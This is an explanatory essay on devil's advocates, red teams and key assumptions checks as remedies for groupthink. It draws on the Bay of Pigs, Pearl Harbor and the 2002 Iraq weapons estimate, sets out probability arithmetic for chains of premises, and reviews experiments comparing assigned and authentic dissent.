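# Devil's advocates, red teams and key assumptions checks as remedies for groupthink, and their use on AI race assumptions

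## How groups leave premises untested, and what the methods do about it

Devil's advocates, red teams and key assumptions checks are procedures for testing a view that everyone in a group already holds. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and companies use them because able people acting in good faith can still agree on something false. This happens in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. The group may depend on a premise that nobody wrote down, so nobody asks whether it is true. A member may have a doubt and not voice it. Or the group may have the evidence it needs, but everyone interprets it in the one way that suits the plan.

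All three were present in the planning of the Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961, in which Fidel Castro's forces defeated a brigade of Cuban exiles sent by the United States within days. In *Groupthink*, the American psychologist Irving Janis examined the records of the planning meetings. President Kennedy's advisers assumed that obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and that Castro could not put down uprisings in support of the exiles. Each assumption was wrong, and none of the advisers had questioned the CIA planners about them. Kennedy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also held widely different assumptions about the plan, but the differences stayed hidden because the main participants kept their reasoning to themselves.

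Several officials had doubts. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, made strong objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and Rusk but raised only a few timid questions in the cabinet room. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked the members one by one for their vote but skipped Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about. Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him to push no further because the President had made up his mind. Rusk never passed on the objections of three officials outside the group.

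The group went on believing that it could conceal the American role even after news of the plan began to leak. Janis gives a starker example from Pearl Harbor. Admiral Kimmel, the commander there, heard from his intelligence chief that the Navy had lost radio contact with the Japanese aircraft carriers. He joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, the headland outside Honolulu, when they were in fact sailing towards Hawaii.

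A CIA paper on strategic warning lists mind-sets, biases and cognitive limits as one obstacle, and the reluctance to warn for fear of upsetting the group consensus or angering superiors as another. The veteran analyst Davis (2016), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Analysts*, likewise calls intelligence analysis both a mental and a social process. The mental and social obstacles need different remedies, because an open invitation to speak doesn't help an analyst who has never noticed the premise, and a better list of premises does little for one who noticed it long ago but is afraid of his superior.

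### Groupthink and its remedies

Groupthink is Janis's term for a cohesive group's desire for agreement overriding its realistic appraisal of alternatives. He listed eight symptoms: an illusion of invulnerability, shared rationalisations that explain warnings away, unquestioned belief in the group's own morality, stereotypes of the enemy, pressure on doubters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. Most of this is not deliberate. In Janis's account, members adopt the group's norms and become less critical of its ideas even in their private thinking, which is different from staying silent for fear of punishment. *Solving Groupthink*, a university teaching slide, and Knowt's *Irving L. Janis*, a set of anonymous study notes, list remedies he proposed, including an assigned devil's advocate, outside experts whom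 the leader brings in to challenge the members, and a "second-chance" meeting where members air remaining doubts after the group reaches a tentative consensus but before it commits itself.

The theory of groupthink is much better known than it is tested. Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter, counts fewer than two dozen studies of groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998. The management scholar Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, argues that the evidence is mostly against the theory. He relies mainly on a role-playing experiment about decision-making, published by Won-Woo Park in 2000, that tested 23 of the model's predictions. Two results were significant in the predicted direction and seven in the opposite direction. The evidence is especially poor for cohesion, which Janis made a necessary condition. In work that Moorhead published with a colleague in 1986, more cohesive groups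 showed less self-censorship and more dissent. Aldag also points out that the sound part of the idea is older than Janis's work. In 1932 Richard Schanck described "pluralistic ignorance", where each member who disagrees believes he is the only one and so stays silent.

This does less damage to the remedies than one might expect. Aldag himself thinks they may help when the decision is stressful and high in stakes, the group is still new, and the quality of the outcome matters more than the members' commitment to it. The three faults also do not depend on cohesion. A committee of strangers can miss the same premise if its members have read the same reports. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group decisions, explains that pooling many people's estimates cancels their errors only to the extent that the errors are independent. When shared experience or evidence has correlated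 the errors, the reliability of the pooled estimate levels off however many people join. Ten analysts who agree may therefore provide little more evidence than two or three independent opinions, even if nobody pressed them to agree.

### Which method acts on which fault

| Method | What people do | Fault it mainly acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | List the premises a judgment needs and ask how well each is supported | Unwritten premise |
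| Devil's advocate | Assign a person or unit to argue against the prevailing view | Unvoiced doubt |
| Competing teams | Give two teams the same evidence and have them argue rival conclusions | Evidence read one way |
| Red team | Take the adversary's part, or attack one's own side's plan | Evidence read one way, above all about the adversary |
| Adversarial collaboration | Have people who disagree design a test together and settle in advance how to read the result | Evidence read one way |

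A key assumptions check takes the least effort of these methods and doesn't need anyone to argue the other side. The group lists its assumptions and identifies the load-bearing ones, meaning those that would change the conclusion or the plan if they proved false. In early 1961, such a list for the Bay of Pigs invasion would have had to include the belief that Washington could keep its part secret. The method's weakness is that the people who write the list also hold the view being checked, so they may leave out a premise they all take for granted.

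The devil's advocate is an older method. Pope Sixtus V created the office in the late sixteenth century to vet candidates, as Marchio (2023) recounts in *Analytical Tradecraft*. In a modern meeting, the role lets someone state an objection that others have been holding back, without seeming disloyal. But this dissent is contrived because the speaker is playing a role, whereas an authentic dissenter holds the opposing view. A group can also tame real dissenters until they do little more than play a role. Janis cites the historian James Thomson on President Johnson's circle during the Vietnam War, which welcomed a doubter if he kept his doubts from outsiders and didn't challenge the fundamental assumptions. Johnson used to greet one of these doubters, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

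In a competing-team exercise, a second team has to build and defend its own reading of the evidence, whereas a lone critic can simply object to the existing one. Whoever commissioned the exercise can compare the two readings to see how much of the original conclusion came from the data and how much from the analysts. The best-known American case is Team B, an outside panel that reassessed Soviet strategic forces in 1976.

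"Red team" is the least precise of these terms. It can mean people who play the adversary or people who attack their own side's plan, and in AI laboratories it usually means people who try to make a model misbehave. Playing the adversary directly addresses a failure that Janis saw in Kimmel's headquarters. The staff there reasoned that Japan would never risk a war it was sure to lose, and did not try to see the situation as Japan's leaders did.

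Unlike the other four methods, adversarial collaboration needs real opponents. Each side commits in advance to how it will interpret the results, which makes them awkward to explain away later. A group whose members all agree must find opponents outside the group.

Janis's two remaining remedies fit the same scheme. Outside experts help with unwritten premises, unless they learned their field from the same sources as the insiders. The second-chance meeting gives members a fixed time and place to voice doubts they have kept to themselves.

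### How the methods entered American intelligence work

American agencies tried to set up devil's advocacy after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, which had surprised Israeli intelligence. The lasting legal mandate came three decades later. Fingar, the first deputy director of national intelligence for analysis, writes in *From Mandate to Results* that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq war triggered it. In October 2002 the agencies had issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal assessment, on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The invading forces later failed to find the weapons. The official commission on the failure concluded that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", as quoted in a RAND report on analytic tradecraft.

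The U.S. Congress responded with three relevant provisions in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that they conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate". Alternative analysis is work that challenges or departs from the main judgment. Congress also called it "red-team analysis", a broader use of the phrase than those above, but did not specify which judgments need a challenge or who should make it. Section 1019 calls for regular reviews of finished intelligence by someone who had no part in producing it. Among other things, the reviewer should consider whether analysts kept their assumptions separate from the underlying intelligence and whether they included alternative analyses. Section 1020 requires the Director to name a person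 to whom analysts in the Director's own office can take complaints of bias or political pressure.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned the mandate into working rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) first issued it in June 2007, and the current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has had minor amendments since. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or fills a gap in the information. They should also explain what follows for the judgment if the assumption proves wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators, the observable events that would alter the judgment. The directive also asks them to assess plausible alternative hypotheses, particularly where uncertainty is high or where an unlikely event would have large effects.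 An analyst must therefore write down most of what a key assumptions check produces, but the directive does not require a team to hold the check as a separate exercise or to appoint a devil's advocate.

The directive provides an ombuds for unvoiced doubts, a senior official who hears analysts' concerns in confidence. Analysts from other agencies must first try their own agency's procedures, unless they believe those would not protect their confidentiality. This complaints channel depends on someone who already knows something is wrong and is willing to start a case.

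The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) is a how-to manual for structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures for examining a judgment. It groups them as diagnostic (making assumptions and arguments visible), contrarian (challenging current thinking) and imaginative (opening up other scenarios). The introduction discusses the "mind-set" challenge of understanding complex events from incomplete and ambiguous information, given the limits of the human mind. Fear of the boss is not among the problems it opens with, which matters to readers who want to use the manual to get people to speak up in meetings.

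### The belief to be tested, and what would count as success

The same methods can be used to test the AGI race narrative, a belief that now shapes policy and company strategy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ. According to the narrative, the United States and China are competing to build it first, and the winner will gain a lasting advantage.

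Anyone running such a test needs to decide beforehand what would count as success. It could mean at least three things: more accurate judgments, better reasoning, or a changed decision. A challenge can succeed without proving the majority wrong, because majorities are often right and challenging a correct view can still expose a weak argument or a missing contingency plan.

Accuracy is the hardest to show, because one corrected error proves little. Suppose a group's view is right nine times in ten, and a challenge overturns a wrong view with probability *r* and a right one with probability *f*. If overturning a wrong view always leads the group to the right one, the share of correct judgments changes from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − *f*) + 0.1*r*, which is an improvement only if *r* is more than nine times *f*. A devil's advocate who corrects half of the group's errors therefore lowers its accuracy if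 he also overturns more than one in eighteen of its correct views. The challenge may still be worthwhile if missing an attack is far worse than raising a false alarm. To estimate both rates, researchers need many judgments with known outcomes, some challenged and some not, because famous failures that a critic would have caught are evidence only about *r*.

Better reasoning is easier to observe, because reviewers can read the finished work and mark whether it states its premises and deals with alternatives. At RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications this way in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than the rest, though the key assumptions in some of them were still hard to identify.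 This finding is about breadth, and the researchers drew no definitive conclusion from it. Analysts who choose to use a technique may also be more careful to begin with. Directive 203 lists accuracy as one of nine tradecraft standards, so a product can score well on most of the others and still be wrong.

Showing that a challenge changed a decision requires evidence from the decision-makers about what they intended before it, what they did after it, and why. The fact that the challenge took place is not enough. Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright, who opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion, to address its planners, but when Fulbright finished, Kennedy moved on to the next item without asking for reactions. A routine check may even make matters worse. Each time Johnson and his advisers picked bombing targets in North Vietnam, they weighed the danger of heavy civilian casualties as one of four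 factors. Janis suspected, on what he admitted was scant evidence, that going through this checklist helped them feel justified.

According to the Knowt notes, Janis wanted researchers to try out such procedures in test beds, which he likened to wind tunnels, before governments relied on them. Decades later, Artner and colleagues found that the intelligence agencies were strongly promoting structured techniques but had made little effort to learn whether they improved analysis. They proposed periodic reviews of finished work, comparisons of quality ratings with and without the techniques, and controlled experiments. Reviews and ratings can show whether the reasoning improved, but experiments are more likely to show whether accuracy did. Someone would have to interview the officials who read the analysis to find out whether it changed a decision.

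## The key assumptions check, step by step

A small group can run a key assumptions check in an hour or two. It is most useful at the start of a project, before anyone has a draft to defend, but the group can repeat it before signing off a judgment. The steps below follow the CIA's *Tradecraft Primer*, except for the ratings in step 4. Product on Purpose's *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping* (2026), a page of notes in a software library, credits the ratings to a handbook by Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, and Randolph Pherson.

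1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise that has to be true for the judgment to hold, including those that never appear in finished reports.
3. Ask why each premise must be true, and under what conditions it would not be.
4. Rate each premise as supported, supported with caveats, or unsupported.
5. Keep only the premises that the judgment cannot do without, and note what information would undermine each of them.

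Listing the premises is the hardest part, because people hold many of them without knowing it. In passages that a reader reproduced in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), Heuer and Pherson list subjects on which analysts usually fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions. These include another country's intentions and capabilities, how its government usually works, the relative strength of its political forces, the reliability of key sources, the soundness of earlier analyses, and whether anything relevant has changed. A group can take these subjects one at a time and ask what it is assuming about each. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which follows a 2015 textbook by Beebe and Pherson, also recommends inviting outsiders to help list the premises.

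When the group challenges a premise, it should ask whether the premise was once true but is less so now. An assumption can easily outlast the evidence for it if each new report relies on the one before.

The last step leaves only the assumptions that the judgment depends on. For example, the judgment that a president will stay in power for another year probably depends on the assumption that the army will remain loyal to him, but it may not depend on the assumption that the economy will grow, if he has survived recessions before. If an assumption the judgment depends on turns out to be unsupported, the analysts keep it on the list, relabel it as a key uncertainty and look for new information about it.

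### Linchpins and assumption-based planning

The CIA had taught a similar method since the 1990s. Douglas MacEachin, who then headed its analysts, had earlier managed its work on arms control, where policy officials told him bluntly which analysis they could and could not use. He promoted "linchpin analysis", as *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) recounts, and chose its vocabulary to suit colleagues who disliked academic terms. He called the key variables "drivers" and the assumptions about them "linchpins", which analysts had to spell out. In the example above, the army's loyalty is a driver, and the belief that it will last is a linchpin. MacEachin also wanted analysts to tell policymakers what changes would make a different outcome more likely.

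MacEachin backed this up with workshops for managers and a series of notes on tradecraft, and he tracked how well the analytical directorate met the standards. A new course, Tradecraft 2000, taught them in 1996 and 1997. Linchpin analysis differs from the key assumptions check mainly in who sees the results. The check is a meeting that produces a list, which may not be shared outside the meeting, whereas MacEachin wanted the linchpins in the paper that the policymaker reads.

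Assumption-based planning applies the same idea to plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues developed it at RAND for the U.S. Army, which was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead by projecting current trends (*Assumption-Based Planning*, 1993). The collapse of the Soviet Union had shown how badly a plan for one likely future could go wrong. The RAND team therefore started from the assumptions in the Army's existing plans and picked out the ones the plans depended on, which they called "important".

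The planners then ask which of the important assumptions could fail within the period the plan covers. They look for events that would be a change from today, are plausible within that period, even if unlikely, and have some bearing on the organisation. In his 2002 follow-up book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions that remain "load-bearing" and "vulnerable".

For each of these, the planners prepare three things. Suppose an army intends to land its supplies at an ally's port:

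- A signpost is Dewar's word for an indicator that the assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. The army might watch for the ally's main opposition party promising to close the port.
- A shaping action is meant to protect the assumption, or to bring about its failure if that would be welcome. The army's government could negotiate a long-term treaty on the use of the port.
- A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail anyway. The army could survey a second port and store equipment there.

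Hedging is the most demanding of these because planners have to rework the plan as though the assumption had already failed. Dewar and colleagues recommend imagining a plausible world in which it has failed and working out what the organisation would wish it had done earlier. They also say a signpost should be unambiguous and hard for an adversary to fake.

This goes well beyond a key assumptions check, which can end with a list that nobody acts on. It also needs a fairly mature plan, because a plan that is tentative or ignores resources is less likely to reveal the trade-offs on which the critical assumptions depend.

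### The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program", as Kerr recounts in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). US intelligence agencies wrote it in about three weeks. The table reconstructs the check they could have run. The ratings apply the three-way scale to what the agencies knew in 2002 or could have found out by asking one another.

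| Premise | What supported it | What weakened it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq still had weapons that it had not destroyed by 1998 | UN inspectors left that year without accounting for all of them | No inspector had been in the country for almost four years | Supported with caveats |
| Defectors and foreign intelligence services were reporting accurately | Their accounts were detailed and fitted expectations | The CIA had no spies of its own in Iraq to check them | Unsupported |
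| Intercepts and satellite photographs showed weapons work | They were consistent with it | They were also consistent with ordinary activity | Unsupported |
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium | CIA analysts judged the tubes suitable | Energy Department experts thought they were probably for something else | Unsupported |
| Iraq was developing drones to deliver biological agents | Iraq had a drone programme | Air Force intelligence disagreed about its main purpose | Unsupported |

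The first premise had a reasonable basis in 1998, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had obstructed the inspectors for years. But according to *The Senate Intel Report*, a Heritage Foundation think-tank commentary, the agencies assumed Saddam Hussein still had weapons years later because they thought he had not destroyed everything by the time the inspectors left. The question about past and present is designed to catch this kind of premise.

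Analysts then found the premises about sources and photographs convincing because they already accepted the first one. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned* summarises the Senate intelligence committee's findings of July 2004, which were that analysts treated ambiguous intercepts and photographs as compelling evidence, relied on dubious defectors and discarded information that didn't fit. A photograph of a lorry outside a munitions depot is evidence of chemical weapons mainly to someone who already thinks the depot contains them. If analysts then count the photograph as a further reason to believe in the weapons, they are counting the same belief twice.

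The tubes were a different problem, because the government already employed people who doubted the premise. Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004) reports that the CIA did not invite the Energy Department's nuclear experts to take part in its examination. "We were trying to prove some things", a CIA analyst told the Senate investigators, adding that it was not a joint effort. The estimate did record the dissents of the Energy Department and the Air Force. But an agency that has to add its objection to another agency's nearly finished paper has less influence than one that helps to examine the evidence.

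All five premises rested on another that a group of analysts in 2002 might never have listed. They took for granted that a government that had given up its weapons would have proved it to escape the UN sanctions, so Iraq's evasiveness looked like evidence that it was hiding something. The Senate committee concluded that groupthink had left the analysts unable to consider that Iraq might have dismantled its programmes.

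Kerr quotes the committee's finding that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". The committee also found that the agencies had not used their existing procedures for challenging assumptions. CIA managers had neither played devil's advocate nor made their analysts listen to dissenting views, and the investigators thought they should have done both because the drone and tube data had contributed so much to the picture of an aggressive Iraq.

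It is hard to say how much a check would have changed. A competent group would have discovered that the tube premise was disputed, and might have noticed how few of the sources anyone could verify. It would probably have lowered its confidence in the nuclear judgment. I doubt it would have concluded that Iraq had no weapons, since nearly everyone who might have attended shared the first premise.

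The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compares earlier assessments with the October 2002 estimate and says the shift between them suggests, but does not prove, that policymakers had undue influence. If the agencies had kept a dated list of their premises from 2001, a reviewer could also have seen which ones they held more firmly by October 2002 and whether new evidence explained the change.

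### What the ratings imply for the conclusion

People tend to feel confident in a conclusion when they are fairly confident in each of its premises. This can be a mistake. If a conclusion needs *n* independent premises with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the probability that they are all true is their product:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If five independent premises each have a 0.85 probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. With ten such premises, it falls to about 0.20. For the probability that all five are true to reach 0.85, each premise would need a probability of about 0.97.

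The formula also shows that, other things being equal, analysts should research the weakest premise first. Raising a premise's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the product by 1.2, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 multiplies the product by only about 1.12.

Premises are often not independent, however. The general rule uses the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true:

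*P* = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ given *A*₁) × P(*A*₃ given *A*₁ and *A*₂) × …

How the premises depend on each other can greatly change the result. If five premises at 0.85 are either all true or all false, the probability that all are true is 0.85. If no two can be false together, their 0.15 chances of being false add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25. The same five ratings are therefore compatible with any probability from 0.25 to 0.85, and the figure of 0.44 assumes the premises are independent.

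Premises in one field often share a source or a background belief. Suppose the five premises all depend on a belief that has a probability of 0.9. Each premise has a probability of 0.92 if the belief is true and 0.22 if it is false, so its overall probability is still 0.85. The probability that all five are true rises from 0.44 to 0.59, but the probability that all five are false also rises, from about 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 35. The Iraq estimate was close to entirely wrong because the belief that Iraq had kept its weapons affected how analysts read nearly everything else.

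Critics of this arithmetic object that a long chain of premises makes almost any conclusion look improbable. A conclusion may be true even if one argument for it fails, because there may be other ways to reach it. In the 2002 estimate, for example, the Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme but still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding one. Including the tube premise as a factor in the probability of the nuclear judgment would have misrepresented the department's view.

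The objection is correct as far as it goes. If the premises together guarantee the conclusion, the probability of the conclusion is *P* + (1 − *P*)*c*, where *P* is the probability that all the premises are true and *c* is the probability that the conclusion is true when at least one premise is false. With *P* at 0.44 and *c* at 0.3, that comes to about 0.61. If two fully independent arguments each have five premises, and each premise has a probability of 0.85, the probability that at least one argument has all its premises true is about 0.69. With three such arguments, it is about 0.83.

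The remedy is to write down the other routes too and check their premises the same way. Routes that look separate often share a premise. If two five-premise arguments have one premise in common, the probability falls from 0.69 to 0.66. The loss is small, but if every route needs that premise, adding more routes can never raise the probability above the premise's own, which is 0.85 here and could be as low as 0.5 for a weaker premise. In the Iraqi case, another photograph or defector did little to help if analysts could interpret it only by assuming that the weapons were still there.

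The objection is also weaker against a plan than against a judgment. The Bay of Pigs invasion could succeed only if the bombers destroyed Castro's air force and the brigade held the beachhead, so the planners had good reason to multiply the two probabilities.

Dividing the premises too finely can also make the figure misleadingly low. If the group splits a premise rated at 0.85 into two parts, the rating of the first part multiplied by that of the second, given the first, must still come to 0.85. If the group gives each part 0.85 out of habit, the product drops to 0.72 although nobody has learned anything new. So it helps to rate each premise assuming the earlier ones are true.

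### Where the check fails

The people who list the premises usually rate them too, and they may call one "supported" because every report they have read repeats it. An outsider can ask where the premise came from. But somebody has to invite the outsider, and the tube dispute shows that an agency can leave out the experts most likely to disagree.

The deepest assumptions are the hardest to list. Policy Horizons Canada (2018), the Canadian government's foresight unit, tells trainees that assumptions are difficult to articulate because people hold them so closely. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. Dewar and colleagues therefore supplement what members can remember with documents, interviews and observation of how the organisation works.

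One way around the problem is to start from the opposite conclusion. In "What If?" analysis, which Heuer and Pherson also describe, analysts imagine that an unexpected event has happened and explain how it came about. In 2002, a group could have imagined that inspectors had searched Iraq freely and found nothing. To explain that result, someone would have had to say why a disarmed Saddam might keep others guessing, which would have brought the premise about proving his innocence up for discussion. This still depends on the group taking the exercise seriously.

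The ratings have no agreed scale either. Heuer and Pherson's middle category is "supported with caveats", Beebe and Pherson's is "uncertain", and Policy Horizons Canada sorts assumptions into credible, uncertain and vulnerable. These scales do not measure quite the same thing, since a well-supported assumption about the present can be very vulnerable over thirty years. Ordinary words for probability cause similar confusion. Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry into British intelligence on Iraq found that readers saw shades of meaning in "likely" and "probable", while the analysts had chosen between them for style.

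The differences become serious when the probabilities of several premises are multiplied. If one analyst uses "supported" for a probability of 0.7 and another uses it for 0.95, five supported premises have a combined probability of 0.17 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Asking for numbers exposes the disagreement, but the numbers are still opinions. Product on Purpose makes this point about charts that plot assumptions by importance and evidence, which look like measurements but show only the group's judgment. It also says the most common failure is to draw up a neat list of risky assumptions and then test none of them.

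Whether the check makes judgments more accurate is unknown. Product on Purpose reports no controlled or comparative study that isolates the check from other techniques, though the page is not a systematic review and may have missed one. Artner and colleagues reported greater breadth for structured techniques in general, not for this check alone. Pherson has often said that about one assumption in four collapses on careful examination, but Product on Purpose could not trace the figure to any study.

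## What experiments on groups show about assigned devil's advocates

Researchers have tested devil's advocates far more often than key assumptions checks. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counts 52 studies of devil's advocacy and a related method, dialectical inquiry, in the fifty years after the first study. Experiments in management research generally favour appointing an advocate. Social psychologists have instead compared appointed advocates with people who really disagree, and have found the advocates less effective.

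### What the role asks of a person

Chiang (2024) describes a devil's advocate as someone who attacks the prevailing view, which is meant to provoke debate, test how strong the opposing arguments are and make the group explore more perspectives. The advocate doesn't have to offer anything better. In dialectical inquiry, the challenger also presents a counter-plan, usually built on opposite assumptions. If a company wants to build a factory abroad because it expects foreign demand to grow, a devil's advocate would attack that forecast. In a dialectical inquiry, someone would also argue for expanding at home on the assumption that foreign demand will fall.

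People who recommend assigning a devil's advocate expect two benefits. The group should hear more objections, because somebody has the job of raising them, and the role should give people permission to object. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Devil's advocate*, a page of advice for teachers, recommends appointing one in each student team because a student with an explicit role will feel more comfortable questioning the others.

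The permission might extend to members without an assigned role. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger frees other people to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong. In real juries, she said, the majority on the first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 per cent of the time. But she was talking about a challenger who sincerely disagrees, and an appointed one may not have the same effect on the silent members.

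*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a paper about giving the devil's advocate role to software, cites earlier research in which playing the role threatened a member's acceptance by the group. The role can also change the advocate's mind. In two studies in *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001), people who argued against their own opinion persuaded themselves more when they defended a minority's position than when they defended a majority's. An advocate in a meeting nearly always defends the minority's position, so some advocates may become authentic dissenters.

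### The management experiments

In a typical management experiment, small groups read about a company and write a strategy for it. The researchers tell some groups to use devil's advocacy, some to use dialectical inquiry and some to discuss the case until they reach a consensus. Raters then score the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. When Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared the three methods in 1986, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together.

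The improvement seems to come from making better use of what the members already know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average of what its members could do individually. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not.

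Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with middle managers who worked on strategic planning and were rising fast in their companies. The managers used the methods more than once, which is rare in this literature. Both conflict methods again produced significantly better decisions than consensus, with no difference between the two. Members of the groups using conflict methods also said they had re-examined their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept their group's decision. With practice, groups using any of the three methods made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted more favourably.

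The extra time is a drawback, at least at first. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups but took longer to finish their plans. The researchers had also sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly how many angles a person usually considers a problem from. When members were low in complexity, devil's advocacy led to worse recommendations and less equal participation than any other combination. The uneven participation is a warning about the permission effect. But each of the four combinations of method and complexity had only about six groups, and every group used one of the two conflict methods, so the experiment cannot show whether either is better than ordinary discussion.

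Results from other experiments differ on which conflict method is better. In Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995), devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's advice. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business students and experienced managers ran a simulated company. Dialectical inquiry left the company better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants also liked it more, contrary to earlier results. Fjermestad's *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005), an experiment with groups that met only online, found no difference in decision effectiveness between dialectical inquiry and a constructive form of consensus, although members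 of the dialectical inquiry groups thought they had evaluated the problem more deeply.

In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments then available in a meta-analysis. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite it as evidence that the techniques raise the quality of group decisions. They add that the structure the techniques impose on the discussion, rather than the dissent, might be responsible. A group that must write down its plan, hear a critique and revise it might make better decisions even if the critique were poor.

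When the raters prefer one strategy for an imaginary company to another, that is evidence of better reasoning, but nobody carries out the strategy to see whether it works. An experiment with a correct answer gives firmer evidence. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes one in which teams had to combine what their members separately knew. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. The paper therefore recommends the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, which are probably not the teams that most need a critic.

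### The same arguments from a real dissenter

Nemeth had doubted the method for years before she and three graduate students began to test it in 1998. She describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat in fours, separated by partitions, and considered how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They communicated only by computer, so the researchers could control every message. Everyone favoured a low award, under $150,000 on a scale that went above $525,000. Each participant then learned that two of the others agreed with her. The remaining person either also agreed, sincerely wanted a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the advocate used identical arguments.

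Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced the advocate had more thoughts supporting their initial position. Nemeth concludes that role-play strengthens people's initial view. However, the difference she reports is between the advocate and the sincere dissenter, so it does not show whether the advocate left people more one-sided than no challenge would have.

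One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and in each group the researchers' accomplice typed the same prepared objections. Some participants faced an authentic dissenter. Others faced an advocate whose own opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the majority, or one known to believe what she was arguing. Each participant then wrote down as many solutions as possible.

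Only authentic dissent increased the number and quality of the solutions. The three kinds of advocate did not differ from one another on any measure. The authentic dissenter and the advocate who believed her own case held the same opinion, everyone knew it, and both used the same words. Yet the experimenter's request that the advocate play the role was enough to remove the benefit.

Nemeth argues that people respond differently to someone who is playing a role. There is little point in arguing seriously with an assigned advocate, because nobody can persuade the advocate to change position. The advocate also doesn't show the courage that makes others wonder whether they are wrong. The experiments don't test these explanations separately, but both fit the result.

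The Catholic Church has tried both kinds of critic. It abolished the post of devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth guesses that he still made it examine the evidence more carefully.

### Groups whose members disagree

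In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied how groups behaved when people argued face to face, whereas Nemeth measured what individuals wrote after a scripted exchange. They recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, asked each person for a private preference, and then formed groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

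The researchers tested whether groups would look for information that supported their favourite option and neglect information against it. Real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which makes sense because people who are sure of their choice have little reason to look for evidence against it. The devil's advocate may still have helped, since the result only ranks the two remedies.

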